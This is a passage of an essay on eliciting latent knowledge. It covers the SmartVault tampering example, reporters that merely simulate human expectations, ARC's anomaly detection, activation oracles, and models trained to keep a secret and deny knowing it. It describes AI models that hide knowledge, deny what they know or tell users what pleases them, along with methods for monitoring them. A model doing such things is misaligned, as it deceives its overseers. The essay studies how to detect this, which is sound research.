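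It is less clear where a trained network would hold this single causal model. Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent must learn the true causal structure of its environment to adapt almost perfectly to changes there. They say such an agent represents the world "either implicitly or explicitly", so they don't require a state that anyone could find and edit. They infer what an AI believes from how well it would behave, and some philosophers think belief consists only in how an agent would behave.

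### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein name Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as prominent defenders of interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires best explain it. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Dispositionalists similarly hold that believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true.

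In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett gives the example of a chess program designer who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the program's queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to the instruction "get the queen out early", so the belief, if it was one, was a pattern in how the program played.

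If interpretationists are right about belief, looking for a belief in an activation is a mistake. People understood one another's beliefs for thousands of years without seeing inside anyone's head. Davidson held that beliefs only make sense as part of a largely coherent system, so on his view an isolated state that activates for "the diamond is gone" wouldn't be a belief, however well it tracked the diamond. The SmartVault's AI chooses whichever plan leads to good footage, as would a system that wanted good footage and had no view about the diamond. An interpretationist could conclude that there is no fact about whether the AI believes the diamond is gone, so a reporter would have nothing to report.

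I think this is the most serious philosophical objection to eliciting latent knowledge, but it proves less than it seems to. A pattern of behaviour includes what a system would do in other situations, and the predictor's behaviour consists of forecasts. Suppose the thief plans to hide the pedestal behind a screen, and the predictor would forecast an empty pedestal whenever a guard took the screen down. The pattern of its forecasts then fits the belief that the diamond is gone, even though the footage for this plan never shows that the diamond is gone. There would then be a fact to elicit, and the predictor's internal states would be good evidence of how it would behave in untried situations.

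The objection is harder to answer when there is no stable pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the biggest threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, because a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. If a chatbot answers that the diamond is safe when the owner asks one way and that it is gone when the owner asks another way, it is hard to tell what the chatbot believes.

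Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that language models have the representations, but the dispositions are less certain. Some evidence for the dispositions is that agents that write software can break a goal into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But users supply those goals, current agents usually start each session with no memory of the last, and training may give them only shallow habits that depend on the wording of a prompt.

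They suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

If each conversation creates its own agent, a reporter trained on some conversations might fail on others, and the agent playing Marlow might have beliefs that the usual chatbot lacks. If the model instead has stable beliefs behind its varying answers, it is exactly the kind of model that eliciting latent knowledge is for. Researchers may not be able to tell which is right from the answers alone, but the model's internal states could help. They could ask about the diamond in 100 different ways and record the model's internal state for the diamond each time. If the answers changed but the state didn't, that would be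 evidence of a stable belief. If the state changed with the answers, there might be no single belief for a reporter to find.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim to have settled whether language models have beliefs. They think the question is easier for those who define belief partly by internal states, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but only limited evidence from its behaviour. That seems right to me, and it gives even those who share Dennett's view of belief a reason to look inside the model.

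### Whether the model needs to be justified

Philosophers have traditionally held that knowledge requires justification as well as true belief, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence, instead of accurate, but decided against it. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good writing on the internet, and true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, explain success.

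An honest report can be unjustified or even false. If the predictor wrongly represents the diamond as safe, an honest reporter will answer "safe", and the error is in the predictor. "Eliciting latent belief" might therefore have been a more accurate name for the problem than "eliciting latent knowledge".

The owner, however, does need something like justification. Suppose the search finds 1,000 plans with perfect footage, of which 100 protect the diamond and 900 hide a theft. The predictor is right about all the safe plans and 99% of the thefts, and the reporter is completely honest. The owner rejects every plan for which the reporter answers "gone". This removes 891 thefts and leaves 9 thefts and 100 safe plans, so about 8% of the remaining plans are thefts. If the search then also looks for plans that pass the reporter, it may find many more of the predictor's mistakes.

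Reliability would help the owner, and some philosophers think justification is simply reliability. The sixth sign by Christiano and colleagues already requires some reliability, since it includes the word "robustly". Two predictors that have been right about every plan so far may still differ in how accurate they would be about a strange new one, so the owner has a reason to ask how the predictor reached its answer as well as what the answer is.

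## Translating an internal model into human concepts

Even if the predictor has a belief and good grounds for it, a reporter still has to put that belief into words the owner understands. Eliciting latent knowledge assumes that a correct mapping from the predictor's states to human concepts exists and that training can find it. Both assumptions are in doubt if the predictor's variables don't correspond to human concepts, a problem called ontology mismatch.

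Christiano and colleagues often illustrate the mismatch with physics. People think of the diamond as a solid object that persists over time, while the predictor might represent only atoms. A reporter could still find the diamond by looking for the right arrangement of atoms. The predictor's concepts could also be broader than ours. For example, it might use laws about how ideas spread to forecast what a crowd will do, without representing what any one person wants. If people explain disease by miasma and the predictor represents germs, no exact translation exists, and the reporter can only look for whatever fills the role of miasma in the predictor's model.

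They worry far more about "messy" mismatches than about a deep mismatch about physics, which they don't expect in practice. In a messy mismatch, a network does some of its reasoning in ways that people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all, and that may have no short explanation. The local rules inside Othello-GPT may be a mild case, since no player thinks in terms of which discs a move at A4 probably flipped. A tidy mismatch is also enough to cause problems.

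### The Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues work through a simple mismatch in the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. Only two rules govern how the cells change at each step. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

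Some patterns last. A square of four live cells never changes, because each of them has three live neighbours. A glider is a group of five live cells that changes shape at each step and returns to its original shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain patterns in these counts with a short list of objects. They call a surplus of five that moves diagonally across the regions a "D", without knowing that it is a glider. They call a surplus of four that stays put an "A". If two objects collide, they become "Active", a catch-all for anything that grows and shrinks at random.

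The predictor does represent cells. It assigns a probability P(h) to each possible history h of the grid that obeys Conway's rules and fits the counts so far. Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place at a certain time.

The direct translator has a dictionary that gives the pattern of cells for each object. It looks for the glider pattern at that place and time in every history, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it:

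answer = Σ P(h) × (1 if h has a glider there, 0 if not)

The human simulator needs no such dictionary. From each history it takes only the counts that people would see. It then works out how confident those counts would make a person that a D was there, and averages the results:

answer = Σ P(h) × P_human(D there, given the counts in h)

Suppose only two histories are left, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. In the first, a glider crosses the grid. In the second, there is no glider, but a stationary machine in each region along the route briefly keeps five extra cells alive in turn. The counts are the same in both histories, and they would make a person 99% sure of a D. The direct translator gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, or 20%, while the human simulator gives 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.99, or 99%.

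The dictionary can make the direct translator long. A five-cell pattern needs only a short entry, but if the objects people knew were patterns of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each entry would have to specify a million cells, which could take a million bits. The human simulator needs only the rules people use, and a rule like "moves diagonally at a constant speed" is as short for a big object as for a small one.

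The direct translator's computing time grows similarly, because it has to compare every cell of the pattern with the grid. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations get coarser as the objects get bigger, so the computing time for human inference grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the direct translator could therefore be both longer and slower than the human simulator.

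### Penalties on the reporter

This is a problem for one of the builder's most natural ideas. If the two reporters do equally well on the training questions, the builder can penalise something about how a reporter works:

total loss = loss on the questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. The impossibility theorem by Friedl and colleagues leaves room for this.

A complexity penalty favours the direct translator over the human simulator only if the translator's dictionary is simpler than the human model of the world that the simulator has to contain. A direct translator for one kind of question needs only a few dictionary entries. But the size of the human model is fixed, while the dictionary grows as the predictor's variables get further from human concepts. Suppose the human model takes a million numbers to describe. The penalty favours the direct translator if the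 dictionary takes 10,000 numbers, but it favours the human simulator if a bigger predictor needs a dictionary of 10 million. In that second case, raising λ, the weight on the penalty, makes the problem worse.

A penalty on computing time is more promising, because some inference is extremely hard. The direct translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to start again from the footage. The breaker replies that the training questions may not include any problem that is hard for the human simulator but already solved by the predictor. For example, neither might be able to decrypt an encrypted message. If the human inference needed for training is easy, it takes a fixed amount of computing time, and the direct translator will again be slower than the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether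 a clever choice of questions could prevent this.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that rely on the end of the predictor's computation, which contains the finished footage. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. But suppose a thief rigs the camera first, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as the diamond either is safe or is sure to look safe can therefore finish before the direct translator.

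Another penalty would target reporters that work with many different predictors. The human simulator works with any predictor that produces footage in the same format, whereas a dictionary fits only one. However, a human simulator could avoid the penalty by carrying a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. That description could be short. In the Game of Life, for example, Conway's rules take only a few sentences however large the grid is.

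The most sophisticated penalty checks for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the plans being considered share a command that people notice but think is harmless. The predictor correctly assigns this command a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of a real defence, so the diamond will appear safe about half the time. People think tampering and a real defence are equally likely. When the footage shows a diamond, the human simulator therefore gives each explanation equal weight, and overall it reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%.

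Either event is enough to explain the picture, so the human simulator reports both together in only 0.5% of cases. Two independent events with those probabilities would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports one event in 49% of cases, the other in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if they are independent. People could penalise the human simulator for reporting the two events together too rarely, without knowing what the command does.

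A bad reporter could search for such patterns in its own answers and remove them. This requires finding where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the human model might find enough of the errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, the reporter could cheat this way with relatively little computation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and I think it is the weakest of their counterexamples, because it depends on a convenient intermediate model existing.

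Most of these failures depend on a predictor that is far bigger than the human model or very different from it. Whether the penalties would fail on a particular network depends partly on how long the dictionary would have to be. If Christiano and colleagues had to act now, they would train many reporters with different penalties and distrust any plan if even one reporter indicated tampering.

### Testing a proposed mapping

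Both reporters turn the predictor's states into human objects, so why is only one of them a translator? A structural answer is that the direct translator preserves the way things in the world affect one another. Causal abstraction, a framework for comparing a detailed causal model with a simpler one, gives this idea an exact form. Let s be a state of the detailed model and τ a proposed mapping from such states to descriptions in the simpler model. L runs the detailed model forward for some time, and H runs the simpler one forward for the same time. The mapping is correct if

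τ(L(s)) = H(τ(s))

Under causal abstraction, translating a state and then forecasting with the simpler model must give the same result as forecasting with the detailed model and then translating. The results must also agree after an intervention, when researchers change the detailed state and make the matching change in the simpler model. This is like the structural correspondence in the railway example, except that the models must match in how they change.

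We can apply this test to the two reporters. Suppose the human simulator reports a D at step 100 in the history with the machines. Researchers then edit the history at step 500 by adding a square of four live cells in the path of the surplus, and let the predictor continue. People expect a D to hit this A and become Active. Instead, the machines take their turns as before, and the surplus moves past the square. Anyone who saw these counts would conclude that the surplus had never been a D. The human simulator therefore changes its answer about step 100 because of an edit at step 500.

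A mapping from the state at step 100 couldn't do that, because the edit leaves that state unchanged. The direct translator finds no glider at step 100 with or without the edit. The test exposes this human simulator even though no person in that world can see the cells.

One objection is that the test relies on H, the human model, to predict the effects of each edit correctly. If a theft exploits physics that people don't understand, even a perfect translation will fail, and researchers will have to work out whether the error is in the mapping or the human model.

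A complicated mapping can also pass too easily. Suppose an activation merely retains the network's whole input, and the human model predicts the network's outputs correctly. An elaborate τ could compute every human variable from that input. To "edit" a variable, researchers could swap in the activation from another input for which the variable has the desired value. The two routes would then agree even if the network never computed the human variables itself. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry about interpretability in general. When a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's states, the structure people are looking for can easily come from the reporter rather than the network.

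Researchers could allow only simple mappings, but the Game of Life suggests that the correct mapping may be complicated too. I don't see a general solution, but it would help to choose the mapping using one set of edits and then test it on quite different ones.

### When several mappings fit

More than one mapping may pass even a strict test. Conway's rules work the same way in a mirror, so the mirror image of a correct translation also preserves them. The counts rule out the mirrored translation, because it would put D's in regions where people see no surplus. In general, a translation is ambiguous if swapping two things changes neither how the model behaves nor anything people can observe.

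Suppose the vault's back door has two hidden bolts, and a single command always slides both. The predictor has two variables for the bolts, and they do exactly the same job. We could pair the first variable with the left bolt and the second with the right, or the other way round. The passenger's use of the railway diagram settled which dot stood for Alder, but here both pairings explain the predictor's success equally well. A structural account therefore implies that it is indeterminate which bolt each variable represents, and an honest reporter could tell us no more than that.

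This is harmless because both pairings give the same answer to any question about whether the door is locked. It would matter if two mappings fitted equally well but disagreed about whether the diamond was gone. Another of the predictor's forecasts, such as what a guard would find on the pedestal, would usually show which mapping was right. But if a theft left no trace in anything the predictor forecasts, only the predictor's training history could give a reason to prefer one mapping over the other.

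### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to find conditions that guarantee a translation. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same observations using latent variables, which are variables that the agent doesn't directly observe. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. They make three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same parts, X₁ and X₂.
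2. They assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
3. In each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of the latent variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

Alice wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever latent variable Λᴮ Bob uses. She provably has this guarantee if and only if Λᴬ also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent.

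Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A sample from either end reveals the temperature, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one sample from the details of the other. A coin's bias also mediates between two batches of flips, but it isn't exactly redundant, because even 1,000 flips only narrow it down.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴮ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λᴬ, so Λᴬ is independent of itself given Λᴮ. This is possible only if Λᴬ is constant once Λᴮ is known, so Λᴮ determines Λᴬ.

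For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A guarantee that covers every choice Bob might make must cover both, so each part of the observations must determine Λᴬ by itself.

If the conditions hold only approximately, knowing Λᴮ still leaves little uncertainty about Λᴬ. Wentworth and Lorell also show that two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. The translation is therefore unique except for the names of the values, which a few easy questions with known answers could settle.

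In the vault example, people take the role of Alice and the predictor takes the role of Bob. Suppose two cameras each show a diamond exactly when the diamond is there. The diamond's presence is then a natural latent, and any predictor that meets the assumptions must have a latent variable that determines whether the diamond is present.

Now suppose the diamond is there in 90% of cases, visibly gone in 5%, and gone but faked on both cameras in the other 5%. One camera's picture reduces the uncertainty about the diamond only from 0.47 bits to 0.28, so redundancy fails. The natural latent is now whether the cameras show a diamond. The theorem still guarantees that people can translate how the vault looks, but not whether the diamond is there, which is what the owner wanted to know.

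The assumption of equal probabilities can also fail. In the earlier example of the frozen camera, people gave a picture of a diamond a 90.1% chance and the predictor gave it 98.1%. Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observations, so one could apply the theorem only to footage that people forecast as well as the predictor does, but that would exclude the plans people understand least.

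The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the translation or limit how complicated it may be. Bob's latent variable may just be a copy of X₁, so the theorem doesn't imply that he has anything like a map. Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the parts of the observations are independent once we know some value that each part reveals.

Still, Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect concepts to match in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the likely meanings, and different neural networks largely converge on similar internal representations. This is encouraging for concepts such as "diamond", which show up in many places at once, but less so for a fact that someone has worked hard to hide.

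### Looking for the normal reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes avoiding much of this translation by checking whether the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond for the normal reason. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that published the original report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Researchers start with a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They look for a mechanistic explanation, in terms of the network's weights and inputs, of why the predictor forecasts the same diamond in every frame and from every angle. For a new plan, they check whether that explanation still accounts for the forecast. If it doesn't, they treat the plan as suspicious.

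Suppose the predictor models atoms. The diamond normally looks the same in the next frame because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that has stayed stable. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the picture still looks the same, but only because he chose a matching copy. Researchers can notice that the normal explanation no longer applies without knowing how to translate "diamond" into the predictor's terms.

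To illustrate the method, suppose the predictor's score for a picture of a diamond is 4d + 4c, where d and c are internal states that can each be 0 or 1. In the trusted cases, c is always 0 and d is 1 in 90% of them, so the average score is 3.6 and all the variation comes from d. For the new plan, d is 0 and c is 1. The score is 4, which looks normal because it is only 0.4 above average. But that small difference combines a change of −3.6 from d and +4 from c. Because c never contributed in the trusted cases, researchers can flag the plan without knowing that c represents a frozen camera. Real networks aren't simple sums, so ARC needs a method that works for nonlinear calculations.

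ARC suggests practising on toy problems, including one in the Game of Life. Two sensors report whether the cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75) are alive. In training, whenever the second sensor reports a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, the cause is a glider that travelled from one to the other. The task is to recognise new cases in which two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. ARC expects that training a classifier would be enough here, because nothing makes a human simulator easier to learn. The harder challenge is to solve the problem by explaining the network's forecasts.

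This approach suits the narrow aim of Christiano and colleagues, who mostly wanted to know why things look normal. But if the trusted cases contain unnoticed tampering, tampering counts as part of the normal reason. An abnormal reason may also be innocent, as when a guard lifts the diamond to dust it and puts it back.

The explanation also needs the right level of detail. "Atoms obey the laws of physics" can't help detect a theft, because it is also true during a theft. If the explanation included the exact lighting in the trusted footage, changing a bulb would set off an alarm. Choosing an explanation may therefore still require human judgement about which differences matter.

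More fundamentally, ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. It was trying to formalise rough but principled arguments about what a network will probably do. It also mentioned a possible alternative, Redwood Research's causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right and checking whether the network behaves the same.

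### Progress by 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to a problem on which progress is easier to measure. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal ARC adopted in 2025, which is to beat random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on many random inputs. A mechanistic estimate instead derives the average from the weights.

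For example, suppose a unit receives a number z from the standard normal distribution, and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One can calculate its average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without running it. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. If researchers could calculate a trained network's behaviour this well, they would have good evidence that they understood what produced it.

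So far, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has done this for much simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates more accurate than sampling for wide networks with random weights. ARC compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as a later step. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so the result can't yet show how to explain a forecast about a diamond. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve these estimates.

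Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that ARC's plan depends on two big bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for what a network does isn't much harder than training the network to do it, which he gives less than even odds. He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

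He still believes that explanations could help researchers train a model on the causes of what it observes, which is what the diamond's owner needs. But ARC hasn't spent much time on that step recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. A discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that some of what happens inside a network may have no explanation worth finding, and a method would need a way to leave it out. Someone who has returned to ARC claims in a reply there that it has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that these answers are easier to prove wrong.

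## Reporters trained to put internal states into words

ARC wants to understand why a network makes a forecast before anyone relies on a report about it. Other researchers have already trained reporters, which are language models that receive another model's activations along with a question and answer in ordinary English. These reporters are the closest so far to the one imagined for the SmartVault, although the models they report on produce text instead of footage.

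### Training a reporter

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced *LatentQA*, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations, and trained a reporter to do it. Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. Researchers give the target model a conversation in which a chatbot has instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and save the activations. The question might be about the chatbot's tone. The instructions determine the answer, so nobody has to know what the activations contain. In some examples, the reporter receives only the activations from the user's message and has to rely on any traces the instructions left there.

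Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a wider mix of training tasks. They kept the questions about instructions and added seven sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a statement is true. They also had the reporter predict up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the activations, a task that needs no labels. They trained the reporter, which they call an Activation Oracle, on about a million examples in total.

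The oracle is itself a language model, so its input has to look like text. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder an early layer of the oracle adds in one of the target's activations:

h′ = h + |h| × (v / |v|)

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target, and the bars stand for a vector's length. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), which the layer multiplies by 5 and adds to h, giving (3, 9). The result would be the same if v were (0, 2), because the oracle receives the direction of each target activation but not its length.

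The builder's first proposal was also to train on questions with known answers, so the breaker's reply applies here too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, lists how well the learned translation generalises among the technical challenges for LatentQA.

### Rebuilding the prompt

Suppose the target model reads a sentence about the United States, and the reporter, asked which currency the country uses, answers "the dollar". The target's activations may have contained something about dollars, or the reporter may have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the dollar from its own knowledge. Researchers call the second possibility text inversion.

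Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier results could have arisen this way. They use "privileged information" to mean information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They used six sets of questions from earlier work, on topics such as currencies and athletes' sports. They compared a reporter trained on LatentQA; Patchscopes, an untrained method that inserts a single activation into a model; and a model that received only the original text.

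| What the answering model received | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | Accuracy, Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| All activations from a layer, after LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation, no training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Activations gave no advantage over the text. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct a prompt from the activations of one layer, and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the reconstruction. Its accuracy averaged 0.64 across the six sets, compared with 0.61 for the trained reporter using the same layer. The activations contain enough of the prompt for this reconstruction to work.

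We can't tell from questions like these whether the reporter uses text inversion, because it could get the same score another way. The problem is worse because the reporter and the target started as the same model and learned the same facts. A reporter built from a different model would have learned different facts, but it largely fails to translate the target's activations. When Li and colleagues gave Llama's activations to a reporter built from Ministral, its accuracy on currencies was 0.00, compared with 0.79 for a reporter built from Llama.

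Text inversion is closely related to the human simulator. Both recover the observations and then work out an answer independently of what the target concluded, but text inversion reaches a language model's conclusion rather than a person's. In the vault, the reporter might reconstruct the command log and infer that the commands freeze the camera. This warning would help the owner, but it would not show that the predictor knew. And if the predictor had understood a trick that the reporter could not work out, the reporter would answer "safe" even though the internal states it read contained the truth.

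### Facts the reporter has never seen

To separate the two routes, experimenters need a fact that the target has learned and the reporter hasn't. Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people, which gave each person a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on. They then gave the target prompts that mentioned one of these people and asked the reporter about that person.

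In one version, the details suited the names, so a reporter could infer someone's country from a stereotype. The trained reporter got 72% of countries right. After Li and colleagues shuffled the details among the people, it got 3% right. Its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently still relying on the names. In a third version, both the people and the details were entirely made up, and the reporter got nothing right.

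They also did the reverse, training the reporter, but not the target, on the fantasy biographies. A faithful reporter should have failed, but this one named the right food 45% of the time and the right country 12%. Some of these answers may have been right by chance, since each kind of detail had at most ten possible values. But even then, the name of an invented food must have come from the reporter, because the target had never been exposed to it.

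Karvonen and colleagues replied by repeating the shuffled test with their oracles, which had more varied training. They invented 100 people, trained target models on 500 texts about each, and gave the targets a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the three open models, the oracles got about 14% of answers right, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the model. Text inversion can't explain the improvement, because the oracles had never seen the biographies and the names gave no clue to the answers. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the extra kinds of training made no clear difference for that model.

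This answers the strongest form of the doubt, but 14% is a low score for a reporter. The test may partly explain it. The biographies changed the target's weights, but the oracle receives only activations. The prompt "My name is Maria Silva" does little to make the target retrieve her favourite board game, so the answer may not be in the activations at all. Linear probes reached only 25% in a related test by Li and colleagues. This problem is less likely to affect the SmartVault's predictor, because it has to take the frozen camera into account when it forecasts the footage.

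### Better questions

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame some of the oracles' faults on the LatentQA questions. They suspect that the answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations, and that training therefore teaches the oracles to reconstruct text or make things up.

Their replacement uses the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Another language model splits this reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, the model might be about to find a mistake and change its approach. Using these questions instead raised the oracles' score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes, such as supplying activations from five layers instead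 of one, raised it to 0.435.

Such questions make text inversion harder, but they may not prevent it. The oracle started as a copy of the target, so it might reconstruct the first part of the reasoning and continue it much as the target would. A question that another language model finds hard to answer from the text may still be easier for a copy of the target.

The oracles also still make things up. Bauer and colleagues found that disagreement among repeated answers is a useful warning sign. In a test where the oracle had to name a secret word, 46.6% of its answers were right. When they asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least 80% of the attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This filtering removes random errors but would not remove errors that the oracle makes every time, such as those of a human simulator.

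A newer method doesn't need questions and answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words. As Anthropic explains, a second model then tries to rebuild the activation from the description, which is judged by how accurate the reconstruction is. Like CCS, the method needs no labels. But an accurate reconstruction doesn't by itself rule out text inversion, because the target model computed the activation from its prompt, and a description that simply repeated the prompt could be enough to rebuild it.

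### Models that keep a secret

The invented people test whether a reporter can find a fact, but the target would state that fact if asked. The quirky models came closer to hiding what they knew, and Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, went further by training models to use a fact and deny knowing it. They made three kinds:

- The first gives hints about a secret word and never utters it. The word doesn't appear anywhere in its training data.
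- The second gives advice that suits a user of one gender, and denies knowing the user's gender.
- The third follows an extra instruction that appears in its prompt in encoded form, and never reveals what the instruction is.

Cywiński and colleagues checked that each model had learned its secret by giving it a task that required the secret. The trained models did about as well as an ordinary model with the secret written in its prompt. A second language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various elicitation methods. Some methods used only the text the trained model produced, and others read its internal states. Both kinds helped the auditor, but the best methods used only text.

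This result tempers the case for examining a model's internal states. The models trained to keep a secret had learned to withhold a fact in one kind of exchange but revealed it in others. A model trained much harder to conceal something might reveal less in its text.

Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on the same three kinds of model. The oracles found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internal states. They found the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles did at least as well as the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of model. In a separate test, the researchers subtracted a model's original activations from its activations after training on bad advice, and gave an oracle the difference. An auditor could usually identify the subject of the advice, such as risky investments, from the oracle's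 descriptions, even though the prompt was unrelated to that subject.

### What a planted fact guarantees

Planting a fact has the advantage that the experimenter knows the right answer. The checks by Cywiński and colleagues also show that the fact affects what the model does, and training rewarded the model for behaviour that fitted the fact. This is a form of success relevance, which most experiments with truth probes can't show. But the checks don't identify the vehicle that carries the fact. An oracle, like a probe, could answer correctly by reading a trace that training left in the activations but that the model doesn't use. To reduce such traces, Cywiński and colleagues mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data for two of the models.

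Some secrets may not have an internal state of their own. In the gender model, the user always has the same gender, so the entropy of the user's gender is zero, and by Yetman's measure no activation inside that model can carry information about it. The model might represent the user as a woman, or training might only have shifted its advice towards what suits women, and either would pass the check. Researchers can compare a model trained on women with one trained on men, but then the weights differ as well as the activations.

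The encoded instruction changes from prompt to prompt, so the model needs some state that changes with it. This secret is the most like the one in the vault, where people see the commands but can't interpret them. But text inversion is harder to rule out here. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that the original model could already decode some of these instructions, and the oracle for this test started as a copy of that model. The oracle might therefore have recovered the encoded text and decoded it without help from the target.

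None of these designs requires a structural correspondence. A secret word is one fact, so a single indicator would be enough to represent it. The invented people had six details each, but no relations among the details that a model could use to get from one to another. Karvonen and colleagues also noticed that this knowledge was brittle. Their target models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A map of the railway, by contrast, can be used to answer both "Where do the tracks from Birch go?" and "Is there a track from Birch to Dale?"

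A planted fact of this kind is therefore a poor substitute for a learned world model. Planting an entire structure would be a better test. Researchers could invent a railway with 20 stations, train a target model on thousands of journeys, and check that it can plan detours it has never seen. They could then close a station in the prompt, have the target plan a route, and ask a reporter that has never encountered the railway which way the train will go. If the prompt named only the closed station and the two ends of the journey, the reporter could not get the answer from the prompt or from its own knowledge. Changing a connection inside the target should change both the report and the route.

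### An honest second personality

A reporter can be built into the model it reports on. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train a small set of extra weights that turns the target model into a reviewer of its own answers. They keep these weights off while the model answers, then switch them on, and the model writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail. People can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like because it can't affect the original answer.

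Training examples come from giving a model the same task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encourages some fault. For example, a model giving feedback on an essay might be told to avoid upsetting the author. A stronger model that can see both answers writes the review that the second personality should learn to produce. Dietz and colleagues keep only cases in which the model misbehaved and was aware of it, though they acknowledge that they have to assume this awareness because they can't know what the model was thinking. The method depends on this assumption, because if the model didn't know that its answer was at fault, the training would teach it to make accusations without grounds.

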